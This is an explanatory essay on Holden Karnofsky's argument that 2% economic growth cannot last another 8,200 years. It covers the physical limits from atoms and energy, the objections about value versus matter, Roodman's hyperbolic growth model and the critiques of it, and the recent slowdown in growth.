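# Karnofsky's "This Can't Go On" and its argument from unsustainable economic growth

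## What the essay claims and how it was received

In his essay *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky (2021) argues that the world economy can't keep growing for another 10,000 years at the pace people now take for granted, and that people should be ready for growth to stop, speed up enormously or end in disaster. He posted the essay on 3 August 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to work out how to do the most good. It also appeared on his blog, Cold Takes, and on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence.

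In 2021 Karnofsky led Open Philanthropy, which Harvard's profile of him describes as one of the largest philanthropic funders of work on AI risk and biosecurity. He had co-founded it, and was its chief executive and later co-chief executive. In January 2025 he joined the AI company Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). He is a member of Anthropic's technical staff and works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules on which safeguards its more capable models need. In August 2025 he discussed the essay's subject again as the guest on Clearer Thinking's *The most important century* (2025), a podcast episode about whether economic growth and scientific progress can keep up their pace.

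The episode takes its title from the series of blog posts that includes the essay. Earlier posts in the series discussed a strange future that might arrive in 100 years or in 100,000. In *This Can't Go On*, Karnofsky starts to argue that the present century in particular is remarkable, and he tries to do so without relying on any forecast about AI. The next post turns to forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did.

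### Growth rates and doubling times

Gross domestic product, or GDP, is the market value of all the final goods and services that an economy produces in a given period, usually a year. Real GDP leaves out any increase that comes only from rising prices, or inflation. If an economy produces only bread, and sells 100 loaves at $1 each one year and 102 loaves at $1.05 each the next, its GDP grows by 7.1%. Its real GDP grows by only 2%, because it produced 2% more bread. Karnofsky's argument is about gross world product, the sum of real GDP over all countries.

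If the bread economy grows by 2% a year, its output doubles from 100 loaves to 200 in 35 years, because 1.02 multiplied by itself 35 times is almost exactly 2. Output reaches 400 loaves after 70 years and more than 100,000 after 350 years, which is ten doublings. Growth at a constant percentage rate is called exponential growth, and the 35 years are its doubling time. Small differences in the rate greatly change the doubling time. An economy needs nearly 700 years to double at 0.1% a year, but only about ten at 7%, which is roughly the top of the range Karnofsky gives for world growth in recent generations.

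The world economy has been growing faster than 2% a year. Karnofsky uses the lower figure because some of the world's growth is catch-up growth, in which poorer countries (his example is China) can grow quickly by adopting what richer ones already have. Frontier growth, the growth of the richest economies, doesn't include this catch-up. To check his guess, he looked at United States data and found annual growth rates of 2.5% for 2000–2020, 2.2% for 2010–2020 and 2.05% for 2015–2020. A higher rate would strengthen his case because the economy would reach the limit sooner.

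Bread is an easy example in one respect, because a loaf is the same thing in both years. Nobody sold smartphones in 1900, and any comparison of output over long periods depends on how statisticians price goods that existed in only one of them. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* (2021), John Wentworth calls the usual picture of real GDP growth, as growth in dollar output minus inflation, "extremely misleading". His warning applies most strongly to comparisons across thousands of years, such as Karnofsky's.

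### The argument in four steps

Set out in order, the reasoning goes like this:

1. Growth of a few percent a year is recent. It has lasted a couple of hundred years, out of thousands of years of civilization.
2. It cannot last another 10,000 years. At 2% a year, the economy 8,200 years from now would have to fit several of today's world economies onto every atom in the galaxy.
3. So it will end, and people should be ready for stagnation, explosion or collapse.
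4. So this century is unusual, and it may turn out to be the most unusual of all.

Step 1 rests on economic history and step 2 on arithmetic and some physics, so either could be wrong without affecting the other. For example, evidence that ancient economies often grew at 2% in good centuries would undermine step 1, but it wouldn't change the number of atoms in the galaxy, which step 2 relies on. Step 3 depends only on step 2, while step 4 draws on both steps 1 and 2.

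Karnofsky makes the historical point with two charts. The first starts in about 1950 and has a logarithmic vertical axis, where each step up multiplies output by the same amount. Growth at a constant rate therefore appears as a straight line. The world economy since 1950 looks like a straight line on this chart, and a dotted line continues in the same direction. Karnofsky calls this outlook Business As Usual. In that world, 2019 is much like 2018, noticeably different from 2010, and "hugely but not crazily different from 1980".

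The second chart has the same title as the essay and starts in about 5000 BC. Its line is jagged and gets steeper and steeper, and the stretch that looked so regular on the first chart is now the nearly vertical part at the far end. Several dotted lines lead off from there in different directions. Karnofsky describes them in a footnote as rough and "visually suggestive", so they shouldn't be read as forecasts. Both charts use the same data, from *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study by David Roodman of Open Philanthropy. The comparison is effective because only the starting date has changed, though it is unclear how much anyone can know about output in 5000 BC.

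### Three ways for growth to end

Karnofsky defines stagnation as the economy reaching its maximum size and growth essentially stopping, which leaves people to argue over how to divide what there is. Explosion means growth accelerates until the world economy doubles every year, week, or hour. He thinks this could happen if someone developed a technology that copies human minds or does an equivalent job, such as digital people (hypothetical computer simulations of human minds) or sufficiently advanced AI. Collapse means a global catastrophe after which civilization never gets back to today's level of growth. Human extinction is the extreme case.

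An explosion runs into the same limits as steady growth, only much sooner. Karnofsky estimates that an economy could double every year for about 250 years at most, or every month for about 20. Growth would then have to slow, so an explosion would lead quickly to stagnation at a very high level of wealth. Karnofsky admits that the case for collapse doesn't come from the growth data. He takes it from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, in which Ord argues that asteroids and other natural dangers are unlikely to bring civilization down. Karnofsky worries more about climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI, though he finds these dangers very hard to quantify.

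Karnofsky does not present the list as complete. He adds, "Or maybe something else will happen," and one of the dotted lines on the second chart zigzags to show centuries of growth alternating with centuries of shrinkage. A catastrophe followed by a full recovery would belong there, because his definition of collapse requires that the economy never fully recovers.

Karnofsky doesn't think stagnation is the most likely future, because growth has sped up over the long run, and he writes that an explosion "would arguably be right on trend". Roodman's fitted curve reaches infinity this century when extended forward, which Karnofsky reads as the fastest growth possible before the limits take hold. This case for an explosion depends on the historical record. The physical limit implies only that 2% growth stops at some point, which is as consistent with a gentle slowdown as with an explosion.

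### What Karnofsky concludes

In step 4, Karnofsky makes four claims about this century's place in history, with varying confidence. He states as fact that it is one of the two fastest-growing centuries so far, along with the twentieth. He says it "seems likely" to be at least one of the 80 or so fastest-growing centuries of all time. That number comes from step 2. If growth like today's can last at most 8,200 more years, there is room for about 82 more such centuries, unless centuries in which the economy shrinks come in between. He also says that with the right technology this could be the fastest-growing century ever, by a wide margin, and that it could be humanity's last if things go badly enough.

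He concludes from these that this is "a quite remarkable century, with some chance of being the most remarkable". That is much weaker than the common summary of the essay, which is that this century is probably the pivotal one. Karnofsky puts no number on "some chance". He says he has got this far on "pretty basic observations, not detailed reasoning about AI", and leaves that reasoning to later posts.

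He finds the same pattern in science and technology, though the evidence there is looser. Isaac Asimov's *Chronology of Science and Discovery* lists the most important inventions and discoveries from 4 million BC onwards, and 553 of its 654 pages, or about 85%, cover the time after 1500. Karnofsky also points to a dataset that scores historical figures by how much reference works cover them. It begins in 800 BC and has over ten times as many scientific entries after 1500 as before. He believes the last 500 years or so brought more advances than the several million before them, and that science, like the economy, could now stagnate, explode or collapse.

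Page counts reflect what a twentieth-century author thought worth telling, and Karnofsky grants that such books may favour the recent past. He trusts the pattern anyway, partly because economic growth looks similar, with a lag. That may be so, but then the pattern in science can't also serve as independent support for the one in economic growth. Many more people have also been alive, and able to read, since 1500, which would produce some of the clustering even if each person was no more inventive than before. He could accept this last point, because the explosion he describes depends on the same mechanism, a great increase in the number of minds working on new ideas.

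Near the end of the essay, Karnofsky compares the world to a plane speeding down a runway. It is moving much faster than normal and still accelerating, and there isn't enough runway to do this much longer. To him, most news and commentary sounds like the passengers discussing how to sit comfortably in a seatbelt, how nice it is to watch the white lines go by with the family, and whose fault the noise is. He thinks some people should still plan for steady growth while others plan for its end, but he complains that almost all of them plan for steady growth.

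However, the image of the plane on the runway is more urgent than the calculation in step 2. A limit 8,200 years away would leave plenty of time. The urgency comes from the plane's acceleration, and for that Karnofsky depends on his reading of the historical record.

### The LessWrong review

LessWrong holds an annual vote to find out which old posts have lasted, about a year after the end of the year in which they were published. Members first nominate posts by voting for them, then write reviews. *The 2021 Review Phase* explains that a post needs at least one review to reach the final ballot, where members can vote each post up or down and cast stronger votes for posts they consider more important.

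*This Can't Go On* came fifth in the vote on posts from 2021 (it is number 4 on the published list, which starts at 0). *Voting Results for the 2021 Review* (2023) reports 452 nominations, 149 posts with at least one review, and 238 voters. Another post from the same series, *All Possible Views About Humanity's Future Are Wild*, came 17th, and the introduction to the series came 124th, which suggests that voters were responding more to the argument in *This Can't Go On* than to the series.

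In *Prizes for the 2021 Review* (2023), Raemon awarded prize money mainly by a weighted score that counted votes from members with a high reputation on the site three times. Two posts scored well above the rest and won gold. Karnofsky's essay was in the next group and won a Silver Prize of $600. He won another $400 for *All Possible Views*, but declined the whole $1,000 to avoid any potential conflict of interest.

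A high place in this vote is evidence that the essay influenced the readers of one forum, many of whom were already interested in the far future and AI. It is weaker evidence that the argument had withstood serious criticism. The organizers hoped each of the top 10 to 20 posts would receive a significant critical analysis, but the LessWrong copy of *This Can't Go On* has only two short reviews, both favourable.

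One reviewer called the general claim incredibly important, well argued and not obvious to many people, but objected that value is not the same as the consumption of material resources, so the limits on growth may be much higher than Karnofsky calculates. Two replies disputed this. The first argued that nearly all value has come from material consumption. The second argued that Karnofsky's limit, at several world economies per atom, is already generous enough to more than make up for the difference. It added that physics also restricts how much information fits into a region of space, so even an economy of pure computation could not grow forever.

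The other reviewer had referred people to this essay far more often than to anything else Karnofsky wrote in those two years, especially for its chart of the size of the economy. The reviewer noted that other arguments reach similar conclusions, including an older one that there was only one industrial revolution, but that this one has "a more minimal set of assumptions". That seems right about the second and third steps, which require only a growth rate, a finite stock of matter and some multiplication, and no opinion about AI. But the reviewer's conclusion was that the last few centuries or millennia must be an abnormal time, unless history is very cyclical, whereas Karnofsky had set out to show something about a single century.

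## Could 2% growth last another 8,200 years?

An economy that grows by 2% a year for 8,200 years ends up 1.02^8200 times its present size, or about 3×10^70 times. To estimate the number of atoms in the galaxy, Karnofsky took the highest estimate of the Milky Way's mass listed on Wikipedia, 4.5 trillion times the mass of the sun, and divided it by the mass of a hydrogen atom, which gives 5.4×10^69 atoms. The economy would therefore have to produce, per atom, about six times what the whole world now produces in a year.

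The count is too high, partly because it treats all matter as hydrogen, which has the lightest atoms. Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*, estimate that only about 6.5% of the galaxy's mass is ordinary matter, which on their estimate of the total mass leaves roughly 10^68 atoms. No one could collect them all within 8,200 years, because the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across.

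But the exact number of atoms hardly matters. At 2% a year an economy grows tenfold every 116 years, so if Karnofsky's count is ten times too high, the limit arrives 116 years sooner. If we count only the Earth's atoms, about 10^50, the economy would reach one of today's world economies per atom in about 5,800 years. A million extra galaxies would add only about 700 years.

Karnofsky took the idea from the economist Robin Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson (2009), in *Limits to growth*, argued that present growth rates could not last ten thousand years. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes a passage in which Hanson assumes the world economy doubles every fifteen years, or grows by almost 5% a year. After ten thousand years it would be 10^200 times larger, and each atom in the galaxy would have to support the equivalent of 10^140 people at today's standard of living.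 Karnofsky makes the same point assuming much slower growth, with a doubling time of 35 years.

### The energy version

Karnofsky also cites a calculation by the physicist Tom Murphy, who counts energy instead of atoms and reaches a limit much sooner. Murphy assumes that energy use starts at 12 terawatts and grows by 2.3% a year, or about tenfold a century. In the United States it has grown by 2.9% a year since 1650. After 400 years, humanity would use as much power as all the sunlight that reaches the Earth's surface. After about 1,350 years it would use as much as the sun gives off, and after about 2,500, as much as all the stars in the galaxy. Karnofsky admits he doesn't know whether an average star is as bright as the sun, but a tenfold error in brightness would again move the date by only a century.

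Heat could stop this growth well before the starlight runs out. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, and Murphy calculates that after about 400 years of such growth the Earth's surface would be hot enough to boil water. Moving industry into space would avoid this.

Murphy's limits apply to energy, though, and an economy can grow without using more of it. *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) starts from the identity that growth in power use equals population growth plus growth in income per person, minus growth in output per unit of energy. Between 1965 and 2020, population grew by 1.54% a year, income per person by 1.73% and output per unit of energy by 1.2%, so power use grew by 2.07%. If output per unit of energy kept growing at that rate and population stayed constant, income per person could keep growing by 1.2% a year with no increase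 in power use.

Whether efficiency will keep improving depends on innovation. Abbot and Malani borrow a model from growth economics in which productivity grows at a rate of αL^λ/A^β, where L is the number of workers, A is the current level of productivity, α is a constant, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. They set λ to 1, so doubling the workforce doubles the rate of innovation. They then ask when waste heat would make the Earth uninhabitable if output kept growing at its historical rate. With β at 2.5, the median of earlier estimates across industries, it takes less than 100 years. With β at 1.1 it takes just under 200 years, and at 1 it takes more than a thousand. At 0.9 it never happens, though Abbot and Malani take "never" to mean only "not for at least a thousand years". The earlier estimates of β range from 0.9 to 7.2, so the date can't be determined from the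 model.

If power use stayed constant, even 1.2% annual growth for 8,200 years would require each watt to support 3×10^42 times as much output as it does now. Better energy conversion can't supply that. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* (2023), which builds unavoidable energy losses into an economic model, puts the efficiency of present solar cells at about 20% and the absolute limit at about 70%. Nearly all of the increase would have to come from people valuing what they do with the energy more.

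### Value and matter

A LessWrong reviewer raised the main objection to the atoms calculation, which is that GDP measures value, and value need not grow in step with matter. The economist Bryan Caplan had already made this objection in a 2009 exchange with Hanson, writing on the economics website Econlib that "Economics is about value, not matter." Caplan asked how a shortage of atoms could stop people from having everything they want if they accept vivid virtual goods as substitutes for real ones.

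Hanson's numbers did not change Caplan's mind. In Econlib's *Robin's Atoms* (2009), Caplan imagined a universe with one person and one very good virtual reality machine, in which whatever that person thinks of happens. He asked why we shouldn't say that this person's standard of living is infinitely greater than ours. A commenter reasonably answered that people satisfy their most important wishes first, so each further wish adds less, and an endless series of shrinking amounts can have a finite total. Hanson, too, doubted that virtual experiences could raise living standards that far.

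Readers of Karnofsky's essay made the objection with more ordinary examples. Someone who invents an algorithm for a hard problem and sells it as a service adds to GDP, and the value of the service doesn't depend on how many atoms it took. If the algorithm replaces a slower one, the economy grows while using less matter. Email similarly replaced letters, which needed paper and vans, and it is faster and easier to search. A megabyte of computer memory cost about $100 in 1990 and $0.003 in 2020.

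These examples show that value can grow faster than matter, but not that it can do so for 8,200 years. An economy growing at 2% a year would match the roughly 33,000-fold fall in the price of memory in only about 530 years. To keep growing for 8,200 years, it would need more than 15 successive improvements of that size in everything people value. Another reader imagined a single-atom brain implant that replaces every computer and screen. Even that would not be enough, because every atom in the galaxy, including the implant, would have to be worth more than everything the world now produces.

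A commenter defending the objection argued for a higher ceiling using the Bekenstein bound, which limits how much information a region of space can hold, given its size and the mass and energy inside it. The commenter's rough figure for the galaxy was 2.6×10^105 bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of possible arrangements, so that many bits allow 2^(2.6×10^105) arrangements, which is vastly more than 3×10^70. The commenter argued that physics therefore leaves plenty of room for arrangements that people would value more.

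The reply was that a huge number of possible states doesn't imply that any of them is very valuable. A computer with 10 gigabytes of memory has unimaginably more possible states than a computer with one, but it can keep only about ten times as many browser tabs open, and nobody would pay correspondingly more for it. If value grows in proportion to the number of bits, as this example suggests, the limit on growth is again close. Even if today's whole economy used a single bit, 2% growth would fill the galaxy's capacity in about 12,400 years.

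### What real GDP measures over thousands of years

Part of the disagreement is about what is supposed to grow. In *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, Wentworth describes an economy that produces 3 units of apples and 3 units of brass, at $1 each. A new technique cuts the price of brass to 10 cents, and people make 15 units of it, while the price and output of apples stay the same. At the old prices, output has tripled from $6 to $18. At the new prices, it has grown only 36%, from $3.30 to $4.50. Statisticians who use recent prices therefore give little weight to goods that have become much cheaper, and real GDP mostly reflects the goods that technology has changed least. Wentworth thinks this is why American real GDP has grown only about sixfold since 1960, despite smartphones and the internet.

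Many countries now use chaining, in which statisticians compare each year only with the next and multiply the results together. The American version averages growth at old and new prices, which gives roughly a doubling in the apples-and-brass economy. A commenter on *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?* pointed out that real GDP growth is still hard to interpret over long periods. A price shows what one more unit of something is worth to its buyers, so over a year or two, real GDP growth can show how much better off people are, measured in extra units of some familiar good. Over centuries, nobody can tell from prices alone how much that good still adds to people's lives.

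So real GDP can grow faster or slower than welfare. Another commenter imagined a pill that makes people immortal. Once everyone has taken it, sales fall to zero and the manufacturer goes bankrupt, though few inventions could do more good. Conversely, statisticians could record 2% growth every year for 8,200 years without anyone's life becoming 3×10^70 times better.

### Karnofsky's follow-up and a rejoinder

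Karnofsky answers the value objection in *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”* by assuming "2% really real growth", meaning that whatever is valuable about the world's output grows by 2% each year. He accepts that a small amount of matter could in principle hold enormous value. If someone discovered an experience that the market valued at $10^85, about 10^71 times the world's current annual output, one person having it would be enough to make the economy as large as 8,200 years of growth requires.

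He then argues that someone who valued an experience that much, and judged gambles only by their average result, would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of having it. If there were one person for every atom in the galaxy and they all took this gamble, there would be about a 90% chance that all of them would die. Karnofsky concludes that the experience would have to be unfathomably better than anything any human has known.

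His other illustration supposes, implausibly, that the best second of someone's life is worth as much as the world's output for a year, and that a "perfect year" consists entirely of such seconds. If every atom in the galaxy were a person having a perfect year, 2% growth would reach that level in 9,150 years. Karnofsky counts 3×10^8 seconds in a year instead of about 3×10^7, so the date should be about 116 years earlier. After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those people would need a year about 20 billion times better than the perfect one.

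Karnofsky grants that 2% growth could still last another 8,200 years and that he never meant his argument as a mathematical proof. He thinks a civilization able to create so much value would more likely work out the best way to arrange matter and approach the limit quickly than improve by 2% a year for thousands of years. He also asks what reason there is to expect 2% growth for so long, apart from a trend only a couple of hundred years old.

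One critic, who expects growth to slow greatly rather than stop, compared the gamble with real differences in wealth. GDP per person is more than twice as high in the United States as in Greece, but the critic doubts that a Greek would accept a 50% chance of death to move there. Americans are also about 50 times richer than people in the Roman Empire were, yet few would accept a 50 in 51 chance of death to avoid living in ancient Rome. The critic guesses that life in modern America is perhaps five times better than life in ancient Rome, and thinks most people would refuse the gamble even at odds based on that figure.

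These examples refute the assumption that people's welfare rises in proportion to their income, and they make the gamble a poor measure of value. (Karnofsky had already called his assumption about risk "iffy" in a footnote.) Suppose instead that welfare rises with the logarithm of income, as economists often assume, so that every doubling of income adds the same amount. With a constant population, 8,200 years of 2% growth is 234 doublings. The critic puts American income at more than 150 times that of societies before the year 1000, which is a little over seven doublings. The whole 8,200 years would then improve welfare about 32 times as much as the rise from those societies' income to America's did, which is far less than a factor of 10^70.

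Karnofsky's claim about "really real" growth assumes that value itself grows by 2% a year, so the examples don't refute it. They do suggest that growth over the past two centuries was not of that kind. If being 50 times richer makes life only five times better, 2% annual growth in income is about 0.8% annual growth in welfare. At that rate, welfare would take nearly 20,000 years to grow as much as it does in 8,200 years under Karnofsky's assumption.

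The critic also argues that intuitions about atoms are unreliable, since a single hydrogen atom can in theory store 4 million bits of information, far more than most people would guess. But that is only half a megabyte, about enough for one photograph. Karnofsky's calculation needs the same atom to sustain several world economies, so the figure supports his argument more than the critic's.

### Two attempts at a firmer limit

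A reader of the essay tried to set an upper limit on how much anything can be worth, based on the risks people will take. Most people would rather face a one-in-a-million chance of death than pay $1,000, so they value their own lives at no more than $1 billion. A typical person also wouldn't accept the near-certain death of everyone for a one-in-a-million chance of getting something, however good it was. If that person cares about the deaths of 10 billion people at most 10 billion times as much as about their own, nothing can be worth more to them than $10^25. At 2% growth, the world economy would reach that figure in roughly 1,280 years.

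The $1,000 figure is the weak point because it reflects how rich people are today. If people will always pay a millionth of their wealth to avoid a one-in-a-million risk of death, the limit rises as they get richer and never stops growth. The reader who proposed the limit accepted that it applied to welfare and might not apply to GDP, and suggested measuring something physical instead, such as the entropy that human activity produces.

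Sandberg and Manheim start from physics. They value humanity's future output at $50 quadrillion if it stays at today's level, and ask what annual return over 100,000 years would turn that sum into everything the galaxy could produce. (The sum should be $5 quadrillion, but the error barely changes the results.) If people turned all the matter in the galaxy into human beings who each produced $1 million a year, the return would be 0.08% a year. If each of them produced as much as the whole world does now, it would be 0.1%. Even if each produced 10^100 dollars a year, it would be only 0.3%, or about 0.5% if settling the galaxy took 60,000 years.

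These are averages over a very long time, so they don't rule out 2% growth for the first 8,200 years. With 2% growth, the economy would reach its maximum yearly output after about 3,800 years at $1 million per person, or about 14,700 years at 10^100 dollars per person. Whether growth could last another 8,200 years therefore still depends on how much value one person can produce, and Sandberg and Manheim choose those amounts only to be generous.

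Sandberg and Manheim get a stronger result for the long run from the speed of light. A civilization can't expand faster than light, so the volume it can reach grows at most with the cube of time. If a given amount of matter can yield only a limited amount of value, growth must eventually slow to that pace, which is about 0.04% a year after 8,200 years of expansion. They also argue that any kind of value has an upper limit, because a finite region of space can be in only finitely many states. But the largest number the galaxy could store has about 3×10^133 digits, and 2% growth would take more than 10^135 years to reach it. Physics alone therefore doesn't rule out another 8,200 years of 2% growth. The limits that would rule it out also depend on a judgement about how much value people could get from a given amount of matter.

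## What the record of past growth suggests about the future

Karnofsky expects an explosion rather than stagnation because growth has sped up over thousands of years, and stagnation would require that trend to reverse. His data come from Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), which estimates yearly world output at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BC, $741 billion in 1820 and $73.6 trillion in 2019, all in 1990 dollars. Growth averaged about 0.05% a year before 1820 and 2.3% a year after it. Anyone in 1700 who expected the old pace to continue would have been badly wrong, and someone who now expects 2% indefinitely could be making the same mistake.

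### Roodman's curve

Growth is hyperbolic when the growth rate itself rises as the economy gets bigger. In the simplest case, the growth rate is proportional to the economy's size. If the economy grows at 2% now, it will grow at 4% once it has doubled and at 8% once it has quadrupled. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25, and so on. This infinite series of doubling times adds up to 50 years, at which point output reaches infinity. With steady growth of 2%, output after 50 years would be only about 2.7 times its current size.

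Roodman fitted a more flexible version of this curve to world output from 10,000 BC to 2019. In his equation the growth rate is sy^B, where y is output, s is a constant, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. Growth is exponential if B is 0 and follows the simple case above if B is 1. For any B greater than 0, output eventually reaches infinity. In *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, the technical paper behind the study, Roodman (2020) estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of the economy raises its growth rate by nearly half.

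The full model also includes a small term for depreciation and random shocks, which represent events such as plagues and lucky inventions. Roodman used it to simulate thousands of alternative histories. Output explodes by 3000 BC in one of them, and in others it still hasn't exploded by AD 5000. Real output mostly stays between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the simulations. When he starts the simulations from 2019, the median date for infinite output is 2047, give or take 16 years, and the chance that output never becomes infinite is about 1 in 10^69.

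Roodman got similar dates from other versions of the data. Starting the data a million years ago gives 2060 if he uses yearly figures after 1950, or 2041 if he uses one per decade. But the model does much worse on income per person, where the typical simulated history explodes before 6600 BC.

Economic theory also gives a reason to expect acceleration. If an economy has twice as many workers, factories and skills, it should produce twice as much. If its technology also becomes twice as good, it produces four times as much, because everyone can use a new idea at once. The extra output can support more people and more research, which speeds up growth again. Growth doesn't accelerate this way in the standard model that Robert Solow developed in the 1950s, because the model assumes that technology and the workforce grow at fixed rates. Roodman concludes that economists can explain accelerating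 growth more easily than steady growth.

But the date of 2047 is less secure than the narrow range suggests. With B at 0.55, the curve's growth rate T years before output becomes infinite is about 1/(0.55T), or 6.5% a year in 2019. The curve matches the size of the economy in 2019, but this growth rate is well above the actual one, which was about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019, when output doubled. If we keep the same B and start from the actual growth rate, the date when output becomes infinite moves to about 2070. If we start from Karnofsky's 2%, it moves to about 2110.

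### What an infinite projection can mean

The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues made a similar projection in 1960, for population instead of output. They fitted a hyperbolic curve to almost 2,000 years of estimates and announced, evidently as a joke, that the world's population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. The curve fit the past data but failed within a decade. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020.

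Roodman doesn't expect infinite output either. He takes the infinity as a sign that the equation leaves out something that matters at very high growth rates. For example, it assumes innovations spread around the world instantly. Allowing for delays would prevent infinite output, though output could still become enormous. The equation also ignores natural resources. When Roodman added a stock of resources that the economy uses up, output shot upwards and then collapsed almost at once.

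Karnofsky reads the infinity as the fastest growth the limits allow. This is reasonable if the acceleration resumes, but the resource simulation starts from the same feedback and ends in collapse. Roodman concludes more broadly that the human economy is unstable and might "spike or plunge or follow a complicated path in between". This supports Karnofsky's list of alternatives better than his preference for explosion.

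### How good are the ancient figures?

All of this depends on estimates of how many people lived thousands of years ago and how much they produced. Roodman calculates his figure for 10,000 BC by multiplying 4 million people by a subsistence income of $400 each. For most dates before 1500, he assumes that income rose and fell with population. His income figures therefore fall slightly between 1300 and 1400, although historians think the Black Death made surviving Europeans richer.

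The population figures come largely from an atlas that Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones published in 1978. They wrote that they "haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." Agreement between sources is weak evidence that the figures are right, because many of the sources copy one another. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023), a set of research notes, traces the economist Michael Kremer's widely used series mainly to McEvedy and Jones. The economic historian Angus Maddison also drew heavily on them for the period before 1500.

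In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, the researcher Ben Garfinkel (2020) found very little support for the claim that the growth rate rose in proportion to the economy's size from the start of farming until the twentieth century. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC come from a single speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel accepts that growth rose sharply around the industrial revolution, but he thinks a single change from one kind of economy to another fits the evidence at least as well as a long acceleration.

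The AI researcher Paul Christiano disputed this in the comments with a calculation. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate over the previous 10,000 years would have multiplied it by 13,000. Nobody believes that, so growth must have sped up. But if the estimate for AD 1 is too low, and population only doubled between then and 1500, the same calculation gives about a hundredfold increase over the earlier 10,000 years, which is plausible. Christiano conceded that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are mostly too unreliable to settle the matter.

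Roodman tested whether errors in the old figures would change his results. He raised or lowered all the ancient estimates together, by up to a factor of about 2.7, and the date at which his model projects infinite output moved only to 2043 or 2050. But shifting them all in the same direction doesn't address the problem Christiano's calculation reveals, that one estimate could be too high while the next is too low.

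Garfinkel also estimated the equivalent of B from population data up to 1700 and got a range of roughly −0.2 to 0.5. The range includes 0, which means exponential growth, and excludes 1, the value in the hypothesis he was testing. But its upper end is close to Roodman's 0.55, and even a value of 0.3 would lead to infinite output in a finite time. We therefore can't tell from the data before 1700 whether growth was accelerating. Christiano still prefers continuous acceleration, partly because it is simpler than several separate revolutions. Garfinkel replies that farming and industrial economies differ so much that he would be surprised if one simple equation described both.

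### Hanson's growth modes and Karnofsky's reply

Robin Hanson's *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes* (1998) divides the same history into three modes, hunting, farming and industry, each with a roughly constant growth rate. World output grew by a factor of a few hundred during each mode, and about a hundred times faster than in the one before. If the pattern continues, a new mode could begin within a century, with the economy doubling every few days. Hanson called the evidence for this weak, and in a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he described the data on early farming and everything before it as "pretty poor".

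Karnofsky relies on Hanson in his reply to Garfinkel, *A note on historical economic growth*. He still thinks accelerating growth is a reasonable fit to the past, "though ambiguous", but says he is far from confident of it. He concedes that if better data ruled it out, he would have to drop Roodman's projection and his case would be somewhat weaker. But he thinks Hanson's projection would be a good replacement, and it leads to much the same conclusion. Even if the next growth mode doubled the economy only every two years and lasted for twenty doublings, it would end after forty years.

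With three growth modes, there are only two transitions from which to predict the next. Karnofsky admits there is no strong reason for future modes to follow the pattern. His reply also omits the possibility Garfinkel finds more natural, that the industrial revolution was a one-off, in which case there is no regular sequence to extend. The record still shows that growth can change by a large factor, which is enough for Karnofsky's more modest claim that people shouldn't dismiss explosive growth merely because growth has long been steady.

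### The slowdown

The most recent figures are the most reliable, and they don't show growth accelerating. Roodman checked his model by fitting it only to the data before a given date and then comparing the next real figure with the model's simulations. Output in 1820 was higher than in 95% of the simulations. The figures for 1870 and 1913 were also surprisingly high, but all those since 1990 have been low compared with the simulations.

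The writer Magnus Vinding considers this strong evidence against the model. In *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, he points out that its results are low from 1980 onwards and generally get lower over time. He adds that most economists expect growth to keep declining, and that many technologies have little room left for improvement. Electric motors, for instance, are already about 90% efficient. The research group AI Impacts thinks the long record does support the possibility of much faster growth, but agrees in *Historical economic growth trends* that growth over the last half-century has lagged far behind the trend.

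The economy has doubled only about 15 times since 10,000 BC, and about two and a half of those doublings have happened since 1965. So a model in which growth depends on the size of the economy ought to do well over the years since 1965, even though that period is short compared with 12,000 years of history.

Recent growth looks more like a plateau than a fall towards zero. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) fitted a curve to World Bank figures up to 2014, when the world economy grew by 2.7%, and found growth levelling off at about 2.5%. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) takes 2.07% a year as the historical trend and starts its scenarios for the next two decades from that rate. Roodman's curve implied world economic growth of nearly 9% by 2026.

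Karnofsky's figures for US growth also decline, from 2.5% a year since 2000 to 2.05% since 2015. They are poor evidence of a trend, though, because the periods all end in July 2020, during the pandemic. A one-time 3% loss of output would lower average annual growth by 0.6 percentage points over five years but only 0.15 over twenty, enough to account for the whole difference between the two figures.

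Slower population growth explains a good part of the slowdown. World economic growth has fallen by almost half since its peak around 1960, a drop of a little over two percentage points if growth is now about 2.5%. Population growth has fallen by about one point since 1968, which accounts for nearly half of that drop. Slower growth in output per person accounts for the rest. Population growth plays a larger role in the United States. Roodman reports that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person has grown by a fairly steady 1.7% a year since 1820.

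This also suggests why the acceleration stopped. For most of history, when people produced more, more of their children survived, and a larger population had more ideas. Now people in rich countries have fewer children. Davidson (2021) argues in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* that this change, together with the theory of growth through ideas, can explain both the long acceleration and the steady growth of the past 150 years in the richest economies. He notes in a post, *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, that if new ideas keep getting harder to find, even steady growth requires a growing population. If the population doesn't grow, economic growth should slow further.

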